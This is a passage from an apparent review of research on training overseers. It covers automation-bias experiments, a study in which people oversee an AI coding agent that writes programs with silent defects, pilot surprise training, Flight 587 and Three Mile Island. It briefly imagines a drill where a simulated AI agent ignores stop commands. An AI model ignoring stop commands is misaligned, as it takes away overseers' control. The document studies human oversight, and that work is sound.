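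An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper used the opposite failure, wrong diagnoses. As Bahner and colleagues describe it, operators who met wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than operators who had only received a warning, but they did not look at more readings while the aid reported no fault. The second finding came from an exploratory analysis, so it is weaker evidence than a test of a prediction made in advance. Together, the two experiments suggest that each failure increased checking of the function that had failed but not of the other function.

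Bahner and colleagues explain this by function-specific trust, meaning that operators learn separately how far to trust the aid's alarms and its diagnoses. On this account, a missed alarm lowers only their trust in the alarms. The researchers consider this desirable because an operator who distrusts exactly the parts that fail can save effort on the parts that work.

The students' experience supported such a distinction. By the fourteenth fault, those whose training had included missed alarms had seen the aid diagnose 19 faults, all correctly. For someone with no prior opinion, Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a run of results, gives a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, that the next diagnosis would be wrong. These students' trust was therefore reasonable, though they had also been told to cross-check.

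Whether distrust should spread from one function to another depends on why the aid failed. If two functions fail for unrelated reasons, a failure in one is little evidence about the other. But a broken sensor could cause both a missed alarm and a wrong diagnosis. Similarly, if one AI model both flags suspicious actions and explains them, an overseer who finds that it missed an attack also has some reason to doubt its explanations. Function-specific trust would then be a mistake, even if the overseer had not yet seen a wrong explanation.

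The students who encountered missed alarms had to record every fault and received feedback on how many they had detected, so they may have formed a habit of looking for faults without any change in trust. Bahner and colleagues inferred trust from the students' checking and did not report trust ratings.

Other research suggests that distrust sometimes spreads. Bahner and colleagues acknowledge a conflict with Muir and Moray, who found in 1996 that distrust of one function carried over to others. In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer compared an alarm system prone to false alarms with one prone to misses. When the risk was high, people using the system prone to false alarms rechecked more often, both when the alarm sounded and when it didn't. How far distrust spreads may therefore depend on the kind of failure and the stakes.

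Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every function of the aid. Like the weapon images that airports insert into X-rays, such training covers only the failures its designers have thought of.

The failure that a course leaves out may also be the more dangerous one. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, let people get used to a reliable aid in another process-control simulation, then either removed its advice or made it wrong. Removing the advice made people slower and modestly less accurate in their diagnoses, while wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more. In the Berlin experiment, too, most students followed the wrong diagnosis, while most in both groups caught the second missed alarm.

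### A second wrong diagnosis

Training works much better when the later failure is the same kind as the one in training. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) describes an experiment with 88 engineering students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The researchers warned all of them that the diagnostic aid was imperfect. For half, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. For all of them, it then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end.

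Nine (20%) of the 44 students for whom this was the first failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two (5%) of the 44 who had already experienced a failure. Lengthening the run of correct diagnoses from five to 20 made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected a long reliable run to make people less careful.

Reichenbach and colleagues also asked the students in the longer sessions how much they trusted the aid. Trust fell sharply after the early failure and slowly recovered as the aid got later diagnoses right, but students did not check less as their trust returned. Those who had met the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout the session, compared with 92% for the others. This supports the idea that failures teach a habit of checking that outlasts the distrust that produced it. A trainer who only asked trainees how much they trusted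 an aid would miss this benefit.

The result seems to conflict with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review published the same year by Parasuraman and Manzey, which concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias. The conflict is limited, because a fall from 20% to 5% is not complete prevention and the experiment tested the same kind of failure twice within a few hours.

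*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) republished this experiment with another, in which 56 students worked by hand or with one of three versions of the aid. Eighteen of these students followed the first wrong diagnosis, and 11 of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to refute it. People who noticed the error had slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid, while those who followed it had spent no longer on each reading than usual.

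To find out what such people had taken in, the researchers stopped the 88-student experiment as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had accepted it:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- One had opened them all and reported them correctly, but followed the aid anyway.

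Three of the four who misreported the readings said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard level, as the aid's wrong diagnosis implied, when it had been much lower. These trained people misreported a clear number on a display, which Klein doubted that the crew of the Vincennes would do. They were the exception, since 73 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis recalled all the necessary readings they had checked.

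Manzey and colleagues attribute these errors to inattention, which they call "looking but not seeing". They think confirmation bias is unlikely because the readings contradicted the aid so plainly. However, all three errors about the nitrogen flow agreed with the aid, so students who missed the reading may have reported what the aid led them to expect. Or they may have guessed "standard" because the flow is normally standard. Either way, the expectation came from the aid's advice or from normal operation, not from rehearsing a failure. Making overseers open the right log is therefore not enough, which is another reason to have them record what it contains before they accept an explanation.

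### Recent studies with AI

The nearest recent parallel is *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), in which 36 people oversaw an AI agent as it wrote short computer programs. Each person completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a visible defect that made automatic checks fail, and one with a silent defect that passed them. Transfer would mean that encountering the visible defect made people better at finding the silent one.

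Overall, participants caught about 40% of the silent defects, whether these came before or after the visible defect in a round. The comparison is imperfect because each participant went through the three conditions in the same order in both rounds, and by the second round everyone had already seen a visible defect.

Participants may have been more likely to catch a silent defect right after a visible failure. They caught 12 of 24 such defects, but only one of 11 when a correct program came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this suggestive, because only six people contributed the 11 cases and the defects varied widely in difficulty, with success ranging from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. The effect of timing remained statistically significant after an adjustment for difficulty.

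If that result is right, a single success undid the effect of a failure, whereas in Berlin more careful checking persisted through 20 correct diagnoses. Differences in the checks could explain the contrast. The Berlin students had learned which readings would verify each diagnosis, so they only had to keep opening them. People overseeing the coding agent had to invent a suitable test for each program. In one task, the program was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it silently ignored refunds. A test with a charge and an equal refund could expose this defect, which rerunning the example could not.

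Experiencing a failure in training can lead overseers to check more, but it does not by itself teach them what to check. Participants went beyond the compulsory automatic checks in 65 of 71 cases, but their tests produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In five of those 35, they failed to recognise what the evidence meant.

Feedback on silent defects may have been more useful. After the first round, participants saw how all three of their programs had performed, and their success on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second round, but were better at recognising a defect. Practice with the tasks could account for part of the gain. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap, an expectation that may disappear outside an experiment.

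In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) recruited 418 people in the UK to rate an AI system's judgements of 15 skin lesions. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, while three others saw examples in which the system was confident, examples in which it was unconfident, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the system's answer. Only this last explanation reliably affected how closely people's ratings of individual cases matched the system's actual performance.

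This is a tentative reason to explain how a system can fail as well as show examples of its poor performance. But Ventura and colleagues measured trust and estimates of accuracy, not whether anyone caught an error. Also, an unconfident answer is not necessarily wrong.

### No transfer and negative transfer

Most of these results show that training did not help with failures operators had not practised. The suspicion about drills is a stronger claim, that rehearsal can make overseers worse at handling such failures, which psychologists call negative transfer. Suppose half of the people with no failure training follow a wrong diagnosis. If half of those who practised on missed alarms also follow it, their training did not transfer, but if 70% do, it did harm. A course that fails to transfer needs additions, while a harmful one may need parts removed.

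In the experiment with missed alarms, the trained group did no worse than the warning-only group at checking diagnoses or rejecting the wrong one. This is weak evidence that the training is safe, because the experiment had only 23 participants. With errors split almost evenly, a 95% confidence interval for the difference in error rates extends about 35 percentage points in each direction, so the experiment could have missed a considerable benefit or harm from the training. It also had no group without a warning, so it can't show how either kind of preparation compares with none.

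The experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues does not help answer this question because it never presented a kind of failure that operators had not practised. Wickens and colleagues did not vary operators' exposure to failures in training. The coding study had one success in 11 cases, but with only six people and uneven tasks, this is not enough to conclude that the training did harm.

Comparing the Berlin experiments suggests that encountering missed alarms may make people more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis later. About 74% of people followed the wrong diagnosis when everyone had already met missed alarms. In the 88-student experiment, only 20% of those meeting their first failure of any kind did so. The effect is plausible, since an aid whose only failures are missed alarms may seem especially trustworthy when it does give a diagnosis. But the 88-student experiment came later, used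 a revised simulation and admitted only students who had passed a test. Even those who had met no failure opened 92% of the necessary readings, so better preparation could explain the whole difference. In the companion experiment with 56 students, up to half of those using the aid followed the first wrong diagnosis, so the rate varies a good deal even without missed alarms.

A later experiment with 45 participants was better designed to test this. They trained for three and a half hours on a simulated process-control task, using an aid that was fully reliable, prone to misdiagnosing faults or prone to missing them. A week later, all of them encountered both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Automation bias was very high when participants who had trained with the aid that missed faults received a wrong diagnosis. As in the study by Wickens and colleagues, wrong diagnoses caused many more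 errors than missing ones.

This result comes closest to negative transfer. It would be negative transfer only if people trained on missed faults did worse than those trained on the fully reliable aid. A very high rate of bias does not establish that, because people without any failure training often follow wrong advice too. The differences in trust that training had produced also disappeared during the test, so lingering trust in diagnoses is not an obvious explanation.

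None of these experiments therefore establishes that people trained on one type of failure handled a different type worse than people with no failure training. The experiments were also too small to rule out such an effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 50% to 65%, researchers would need about 170 people in each group, compared with about a dozen in the missed-alarm experiment.

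The participants in the Berlin experiments were students who had learned the task within days. Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students reasonably similar to the people who operate such systems, but warn that the effects of work experience develop over months and years.

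## Airline pilots and rehearsed emergencies

Airline pilots rehearse emergencies throughout their careers, unlike the students in the Berlin experiments. They typically return to a simulator every six months to practise and to take a check they must pass to keep flying. Pilots are therefore a good group in which to study whether scripted training leaves people unprepared for anything outside the script.

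### Why the checks became predictable

Van Oorschot (2017) writes in *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance* that the proficiency check contains no element of surprise. A pilot who fails it cannot fly again until they have had extra training and passed another test. Because a pilot's career is at stake, examiners need to give everyone the same events. They can hardly compare how two pilots handle an engine failure if one engine fails on the runway and the other in a storm.

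Cost also leads airlines to spend most of the available simulator time on what the examiners will test, because they have to pay pilots who are training instead of flying passengers. When NASA researchers asked airlines about emergency training, nearly all said that total training time is fixed, so they have to choose which emergencies to rehearse.

The resulting syllabus no longer matches the accidents that now occur. Pilots routinely practise engine failures, fires and loss of cabin pressure, but the Flight Safety Foundation says most recent accidents involved highly unusual events that surprised or overwhelmed the crew.

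### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams tested how well the standard training holds up. Their study, published in 2013, put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through three emergencies that all of them had practised. Van Oorschot describes the two forms that each emergency took:

| Emergency | As in training | Unexpected form |
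|---|---|---|
| Stall (the wings lose lift) | The pilot stalls the aircraft on purpose | A sudden change of wind stalls it, once in the climb at 2,500 feet and once in the descent at 34,500 feet |
| Wind shear (a sudden change of wind) near the ground | A forecast, a report from an earlier aircraft and a spoken cockpit alert | No warning, and the alert switched off |
| Engine failure just after the point where take-off must continue | Later in the session | On the very first take-off |

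One group of pilots faced the familiar stall and wind shear first, and the other faced the unexpected versions first. Each pilot had a copilot who carried out tasks but offered no advice.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society reported in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) that all 18 pilots responded correctly, and in much the same way, when emergencies came as they had in training. When the emergencies were unexpected, the pilots took longer to respond and often made serious errors. According to Van Middelaar's summary in *Startle & Surprise Intervention Training* (2018), most pilots mistook one event for another, missed steps in the procedure or seemed confused. Geven's explanation was that trainees don't practise recognising an emergency in drills, because they already know what is coming.

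The unexpected emergencies differed from the rehearsed ones in more than surprise. Switching off the wind-shear alert took away information that pilots normally have, and a stall at 34,500 feet may be harder to handle than a planned demonstration at a lower altitude. These differences could make the effect of surprise look larger than it was. The effect could also look smaller than it would be on an ordinary flight, because the pilots met seven emergencies in about two hours, more than most see in a year of flying, and were probably more alert than usual.

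Other experiments suggest that surprise itself worsens pilots' performance. In one, 20 airline pilots recovered from a stall less well when it surprised them than when they expected it. In *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, researchers briefed airline pilots on the correct recovery and later surprised them with a stall. Fewer than a quarter strictly followed the procedure, and fewer than half kept pushing the nose down until the warning stopped.

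Casner's study matters for overseers because its pilots knew these emergencies well. The causes were familiar and only the signs had changed, yet the pilots' skill did not carry over reliably. All 18 had trained in the usual way, so the study cannot show that this training caused the errors. Pilots with no emergency training might have done far worse.

### Predictable and variable practice

Testing whether predictability itself is the cause requires two groups who practise the same failures in different ways. Researchers at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO ran such a test in a simulator, and van Oorschot's thesis describes the experiment. The published results cover 20 airline pilots, ten in each group, flying a model of a small twin-propeller aircraft that few of them knew well.

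Both groups flew 14 practice runs, about half an hour in all. An engine failed during take-off in six runs and on the approach in four, and the rudder failed on the approach in the other four. The predictable group knew which failure was coming and repeated each type in a block with little or no variation. The variable group knew only that something would go wrong. For this group, the researchers mixed the order of the failures and varied their timing, the side they affected, the wind and the visibility. After the first run of each pair, these pilots learned what had failed and how to respond, so both groups received the same instruction.

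The main test combined the practised failures in a new way. One engine slowly lost more than half its thrust during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, pilots had to realise that the stronger engine would roll the aircraft over if they used too much power at low speed.

| Measure | Predictable practice | Variable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
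| Lost control in flight | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Power on the good engine at the critical speed | 56% | 19% |
| How well pilots felt they understood events (1 to 5) | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Time to name the engine failure | 20.5 seconds | 22.0 seconds |
| Time to identify a faulty airspeed indicator (unrelated test) | 136 seconds | 118 seconds |

The difference in landings is very large. With ten pilots in each group, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 27 to 86 percentage points, and even a difference at the lower end would matter to an airline. The groups did not differ on a test of manual flying, so it is unlikely that the variable group simply had better pilots.

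The last two rows limit how far the result applies to people who have to diagnose failures. The variable group was no quicker to name the engine failure, and its apparent advantage in naming the rudder failure was not statistically significant. Its pilots did better mainly at controlling the aircraft after a failure. They also had no reliable advantage with the airspeed indicator fault, which was unlike anything they had practised. Variety therefore helped pilots apply a practised principle (uneven thrust is dangerous at low speed) to a new case, but there is no sign that it helped them recognise an unfamiliar kind of failure.

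The variable group had less warning, a mixed order and more varied conditions, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of these three differences. If most of the benefit came from the mixed order, for example, an instructor could still announce each failure without losing much of it. Three pilots in the variable group also briefly lost control during practice and so experienced the danger before the test, although the difference in landings remained significant without them. The test came soon after practice, so it does not show how long the benefit would last.

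The experiment also had no group without practice, so it cannot show whether predictable practice did harm. Three pilots in the predictable group increased power as they lost control, which was the wrong response. Most pilots would add power in an aircraft that is slow and sinking, so this error may not have come from rehearsal.

### Preparing for any surprise

Nobody can rehearse every failure, so later studies tried to teach a general way of dealing with surprise. Van Middelaar trained half of 24 Dutch airline pilots to use a four-item checklist for managing stress, taking in the situation and deciding what to do. All 24 then faced problems unrelated to the training, such as a false stall warning and a load that shifted in flight. The trained pilots handled the first upset no better than the others, but they did better on the second upset that followed in some scenarios, perhaps because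 pilots need a moment before they can use a checklist.

A larger trial had more positive results. The Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) and the airline KLM trained 40 KLM pilots in a similar technique for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018) reports that pilots who used it collected information more effectively after an unexpected event. Classroom teaching with simulator coaching worked better than classroom teaching alone, but the pilots would need more repetition for the effect to last. NLR and KLM had designed the technique they were evaluating, and they scored pilots on KLM's own scale of good behaviour, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

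Regulators have moved towards less predictable training without waiting for stronger evidence. In 2013 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN aviation agency, advised instructors to vary the type and timing of events so that pilots would not become "overly familiar with repetitions of the same scenarios". By 2018, according to NLR, European rules required airlines to address surprise in crew teamwork training, in training programmes built on accident and flight data, and in training for upset recovery, which means regaining control of an aircraft that has rolled or pitched too far. Upset recovery training became mandatory in 2019.

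These rules add surprise to a system that still relies on standard responses. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) called such responses brittle in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review funded by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). They argued that modern aircraft can get into too many states to write a procedure for each. Researchers are also still studying the basic psychology. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a 2026 simulator study, examines how surprise relates to the way pilots take in information, not which kind of training helps.

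### American Airlines Flight 587

In the experiments so far, predictable training at worst did too little. Training may have done harm in the case of American Airlines Flight 587. On 12 November 2001, the Airbus A300-600 broke up shortly after leaving New York for Santo Domingo, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) described the accident in *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer* (2004).

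A Boeing 747 had taken off about 100 seconds before the crew's aircraft, and the controller warned them about wake turbulence, the swirling air behind a large aircraft. The first officer, who was flying, asked the captain whether he was happy with their distance from the 747. Their aircraft flew into the 747's wake twice.

| Time after 9:15 am | What the recorders captured |
|---|---|
| 36–41 seconds | First encounter. The first officer turns the control wheel up to 37° each way but barely moves the rudder pedals |
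| 45 seconds | The captain remarks on a "little wake turbulence" |
| 51–52 seconds | Second encounter, during a left turn. The first officer turns the wheel 64° to the right and pushes the right pedal 1.7 inches |
| 52–58 seconds | He pushes the pedals left, right, left and right again, by up to 2.4 inches |
| 58.4 seconds | With the aircraft slewing sideways, a fitting that holds the tail fin breaks, and the fin comes off |

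The rudder is the hinged panel on the tail fin that swings the nose left or right. Airline pilots rarely need it in normal flight, and investigators thought they should use it only for crosswind landings and engine failures. The NTSB found that the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive" pedal inputs had put more load on the fin than its designers had required it to bear. A fitting broke six and a half seconds after the first large push.

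#### What the course had taught

American Airlines created its Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program in 1996. Ahern, the airline's vice president for safety, wrote to investigators that the program followed a worldwide review of accidents, some involving wake turbulence. The first officer took the course in March 1997. According to Plane & Pilot's *Pedal To The Metal*, the course taught that the rudder could help control a roll, and that even full rudder might be right in some extreme situations.

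One simulator exercise closely resembled what he later met. Instructors told pilots that they were taking off behind a heavy 747. According to NTSB slides, the simulator then rolled the aircraft 10° one way and more than 90° the other. Without the pilots' knowledge, the software suppressed their controls at first to make sure that the aircraft rolled that far.

A pilot in that exercise would make a normal correction, see it fail and push harder. The pilot would learn that wake turbulence can throw an airliner onto its side and that small corrections do not work, although a real A300 responds straight away.

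The board found that the exercise could have given the first officer an "unrealistic and exaggerated view of the effects of wake turbulence" (reproduced in FAA, 2022). It also found that the exercise could have led him to associate wake turbulence with aggressive recovery, and to develop a way of using the controls that would produce a surprising and confusing response in a real aircraft.

#### The dispute over training and rudder design

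The NTSB named the design of the rudder system and elements of the course as contributing factors. The staff's draft listed the course first, but the board's vice chairman moved the rudder design ahead of it. Two board members voted against the change, as the NTSB recorded in a letter to regulators. One of them, Carol Carmody, objected that the new order played down the course's part in the pilot's actions, according to Learmount in *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective*.

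Airbus blamed American's pilot training and had evidence from before the accident. RVS's *American Airlines Flight 587, A300-B4, In-Flight Break-up, New York, November 2001* recounts that Airbus, Boeing and the FAA had all written to American to express concern about how it taught pilots to use the rudder. American replied that it did not teach pilots to use the rudder in that way.

American blamed the aircraft, according to AIN's *NTSB report AA 587 spreads blame* (2007). At high speed the A300-600 limits how far its pedals can travel, so a short push produces all the rudder available. A pilot who intends a moderate correction can easily make an extreme one. The aircraft then swings further than expected, the pilot pushes the other way to stop it, and each correction requires another. Engineers call this aircraft-pilot coupling. It explains the repeated reversals better than the course does,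 because the exercise taught pilots to make large inputs but not to alternate them.

A third explanation is a mistaken belief that was common well beyond American. Flying's *AA587* points out that many pilots, and even people at the FAA, thought no movement of the controls could break an airliner below a certain speed, called the manoeuvring speed. In fact, repeated full movements in alternating directions can break one even below that speed. A pilot who believed this would have seen no danger in using the pedals hard.

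#### How strong the case for harm is

The link between drill and behaviour is much more specific here than on the Vincennes, where the crew's drills and the intelligence warnings had the same content. The course taught an unusual use of the rudder, an exercise paired it with wake turbulence behind a 747, and the first officer then used the rudder in the wake of a 747. The NTSB's report describes a 1997 flight on which another captain objected to the first officer's aggressive use of the pedals in wake turbulence. The first officer insisted that the course had taught him to fly that way, but the captain disagreed and told him to read the material again.

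That conversation is the best single piece of evidence, but it also shows that a colleague had understood the same course differently. Albright (2021) defends the course in *Case Study*, calling it excellent but easy to misunderstand for pilots without a firm grasp of the basics.

Several facts weaken the case. The board wrote only that the exercise "could have" had these effects. It also found that the first officer tended to overreact to wake turbulence, and he may have done so before he took the course. Other American pilots took the same course without breaking an aircraft, though a harmful habit might go unnoticed until a pilot flew an aircraft with a sensitive rudder.

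His behaviour in the first encounter also fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory. If the exercise had taught him to respond to wake turbulence with the rudder, he should have used it then, but he hardly touched it. The NTSB (2004) suggested that the first encounter had put him on alert and that the aircraft's bank provoked a stronger reaction to the second. That explanation is compatible with an effect of training, because a bank is closer to what the simulator had shown him, but it was made after the fact.

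The course probably contributed to the first large push on the pedals, but the rudder's sensitivity probably did more to turn that push into a fatal series. This is the strongest case of harmful rehearsal among the accidents so far. However, it supports a different claim from the one about novel failures, because the first officer had rehearsed for wake turbulence. He appears to have learned from the drill to overestimate both the severity of wake turbulence and the response it needed.

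A drill for overseers could do the same. Suppose its designers want trainees to see an attack unfold, so they make the simulated AI agent ignore the first two commands to stop. Trainees may learn that the stop command is useless and that they should cut power to the whole system. If a real agent would have stopped when told, cutting the power could destroy work and erase the logs needed to find out what went wrong.

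An experiment with 40 airline pilots somewhat supports the idea that small features of an exercise can teach the wrong habit. Half practised stall recovery by stalling the aircraft themselves and deliberately flying past the alarms, much like the familiar demonstration in Casner's study. The others took over in a paused simulator and had to recover as soon as it restarted. When later surprised by a stall, the pilots who had practised flying past the alarms pushed the nose down less firmly and felt more pressed for time than the others. The experiment compared only these two kinds of practice, so it doesn't show whether flying past the alarms was worse than no practice.

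### The case for standard drills

The accident record understates how useful drills are. If rehearsal works, crews who meet a rehearsed emergency usually land safely, so most of the remaining accidents are ones that nobody rehearsed. The mismatch between syllabus and accidents is therefore to be expected even if drills only help. Similarly, a review of AI oversight that counts only the failures that got through will miss those that trained overseers caught.

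Casner also found that all 18 pilots responded correctly to the familiar emergencies, with little variation. When an engine fails just after the point where take-off must continue, the crew have seconds to act and the right action is clear, so a pilot who stops to consider alternative explanations is more dangerous than one who acts from habit. Standard responses also let two pilots who have never met work together, because each knows what the other is about to do.

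Fairness is another reason to keep standard tests. An unpredictable check might give one pilot an easy emergency and another a hard one, and the second could lose the right to fly through bad luck. Examiners could reduce this problem by drawing from a pool of similarly difficult emergencies, as Casner and colleagues implied when they suggested varying which skills a check covers. But confirming that the emergencies were equally difficult would take many trials of each.

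If a standard response is wrong, everyone trained in it learns the same mistake. For years, instructors taught pilots to respond to an approaching stall by immediately applying full power. Specialists now want pilots to push the nose down first. The FAA's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2022) describes this as contradicting the technique used for decades. Some instructors kept teaching the old method after the advice changed. Drilled habits are hard to change, so drills should cover only actions that are very unlikely to need changing.

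Varied practice need not take more simulator time. Both Delft groups flew for about half an hour and practised the same three kinds of failure. But the variable group was slower to identify some of the failures during practice, so practice scores would have been as misleading here as with the water-jar puzzles.

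## The Three Mile Island accident and the procedures that followed

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back the emergency cooling of a reactor that was losing water. About half the core melted, though little radiation escaped. The operators' instructors had taught them to avoid overfilling the cooling system, and their simulator could not produce the combination of readings they faced. In response, the nuclear industry rewrote its emergency procedures so that a crew could protect the reactor before working out what had gone wrong.

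### A rising gauge on an emptying reactor

In a reactor of this type, water carries heat away from the core under enough pressure to keep it from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer holds water with a cushion of steam above it, which absorbs changes in pressure. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge, and the rest of the circuit is normally full, so operators used the level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the whole circuit held.

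Shortly after 4 am a fault stopped the pumps that fed the steam generators. Pressure rose, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and the reactor shut itself down. The valve should have closed a few seconds later, but it stuck open. Two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started the high-pressure injection pumps, which force emergency water into the reactor's cooling circuit. Water surged up the pressurizer towards the open valve, and steam forming elsewhere in the circuit soon pushed more water up, so the water level in the pressurizer rose even though the total amount of water in the circuit was falling.

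Within about three minutes of the pumps starting, the operators had stopped one and reduced the flow from the other because they believed the circuit was too full. More than a third of the circuit's water escaped in the first 100 minutes. The leak continued until 6:22 am, when the crew closed a backup valve. Accounts usually credit this step to Brian Mehler, a supervisor who had just arrived.

The level gauge was probably correct, although some people later suspected a fault. The operators read it accurately but misunderstood what the reading meant, whereas the Vincennes crew reported a descent that their displays contradicted. In terms of Bayes' rule, the operators had the wrong likelihood ratio. A rising level usually suggests too much water, but with falling pressure it can mean a leak at the top of the pressurizer. Telling the operators that leaks were common would not have been enough,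 because they would still have counted the rising level as evidence against a leak.

### What the operators had learned

Operators call a circuit with no steam cushion "solid". Water hardly compresses, so in a solid circuit a small change in temperature can cause a large and damaging change in pressure. Instructors therefore taught operators to keep the pressurizer from filling. This advice was usually sensible, because the injection pumps also start in events without a leak, when leaving them on too long can fill the circuit.

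The plant's procedure for a loss of coolant described pressure and pressurizer level falling together, as they do when a pipe breaks lower in the circuit. The simulator at Babcock & Wilcox (B&W), which built the reactor, could not show the level rising while the pressure fell, as happened in the accident, so trainees could not have practised this kind of leak on it.

According to the *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island*, the operators' training met the standard set by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the plant's candidates scored above the national average on licensing examinations and operating tests. The commission, led by John Kemeny, still judged the training inadequate and said that it had contributed significantly to the seriousness of the accident. It blamed a shallow national standard and too little teaching of the principles of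 reactor safety. An operator who understood why the level normally tracks the amount of water could have worked out when it would not.

In Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, a former operator goes further and argues that the crew had been trained to cut the injection flow when they saw these symptoms. He agrees that the accident would have been trivial if they had left the injection pumps running, and he also blames tunnel vision and poor procedures. He obviously sympathizes with the crew, but an earlier event supports his argument.

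### The warning from Davis-Besse

On 24 September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a B&W reactor. When the pressurizer level rose, the operators cut back the injection, as the Three Mile Island crew would 18 months later. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so its core produced far less heat, and it suffered no damage.

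Two crews made the same mistake, which suggests a shared cause rather than individual carelessness. But the plants had similar equipment as well as similar training, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of training from those of equipment.

Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior B&W engineer warned colleagues that operators needed more precise instructions, but the company never passed the warning on to the plants. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at B&W plants, but B&W did not tell its customers or emphasise in its training that a valve stuck open amounts to a small leak of coolant. In April 1978 B&W received a report in which an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company, questioned how operators would respond to a rising level and falling pressure. B&W took nine months to reply and did not alert the plants.

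The failure was therefore new to the operators but not to B&W, the company that trained them, which could have added it to the syllabus. Adding it to the simulator would have required reprogramming, but a classroom exercise would have required only the Davis-Besse readings on a sheet of paper.

### Training or the control room

The crew did not close the backup valve, and they cut back the injection. The evidence points to a different main cause for each error. According to the Kemeny Commission's account, avoiding either one would have kept the accident minor.

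The control room explains much of the first error. A light on the panel went out when the control system signalled the relief valve to close, whether or not the valve had closed. The pipe beyond the valve was hot, which should have suggested a leak, but the valve had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to high readings. The gauges for the tank that collected the escaping water were on the back of the panel. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

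Poor instruments explain the second error less well, because the operators had correct readings for both pressure and level. Training better explains why they gave the level so much more weight. A better display could still have helped, because the operators had to work out for themselves how close the coolant's temperature was to its boiling point at the current pressure. The NRC later required plants to install a meter that shows the difference.

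The written procedures were another weakness. Essex, a consultancy that reviewed them, said they had not progressed "out of the stone age". In a human factors analysis, the NRC (1979) noted that the procedures gave no guidance on overriding automatically started injection, or on when to stop the main coolant pumps if temperature and level were high but pressure was low. The operators faced both decisions. They stopped the pumps as the pumps began to vibrate, which ended the forced flow of coolant through the core.

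In *Three Mile Island* (1980), GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reviewed eight investigations and found that most attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failures, training, design and procedures. The NRC had known about many of these weaknesses for some time. These findings are fair for the accident as a whole, but they don't show which remedy would have prevented which error. An accurate valve light would have revealed this leak but not one through a cracked pipe, whereas knowing when to leave the injection running would have protected the crew against both.

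If nobody had touched the injection pumps, they would have kept the core covered, so the trained crew did worse by cutting the injection than no crew would have. Most accidents do not allow this comparison. It is closer to evidence of harmful training than anything in the Berlin experiments, but it compares the crew with an automatic system, not with people trained differently, and operators often need to override injection when there is no leak.

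### From identifying the accident to protecting the reactor

Before 1979 most emergency procedures were event-based, meaning that each covered one accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of feedwater. Operators had to identify the accident, find its procedure and follow the steps. If they misidentified the accident, or if two things had failed at once, they could follow every step correctly but be using the wrong procedure.

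Symptom-based procedures start from the condition of the plant. NRC's *Task HF4*, part of the programme of reforms after the accident, aimed for procedures with which operators could control an upset "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event". The version that Westinghouse, another reactor manufacturer, developed for its plants ranks six functions:

| Rank | Function | What the crew checks |
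|---|---|---|
| 1 | Subcriticality | Whether the nuclear chain reaction has stopped |
| 2 | Core cooling | Whether the water leaving the core is safely below boiling |
| 3 | Heat sink | Whether the steam generators can carry heat away |
| 4 | Vessel integrity | Whether the vessel is cooling so fast under pressure that it might crack |
| 5 | Containment | Whether the building around the reactor is holding pressure and radiation |
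| 6 | Inventory | Whether the circuit holds the right amount of water |

A crew member works through the list repeatedly during an emergency. Each function has a short decision tree that ends in a colour. Red means the crew must stop what they are doing and restore that function at once. Orange means they finish checking the list and, if they find no red, deal with the orange function next. Yellow lets them decide when to act, and green requires no action. The pressurizer level belongs to the last function, whose tree never goes beyond yellow, so a full pressurizer cannot take priority over an overheating core.

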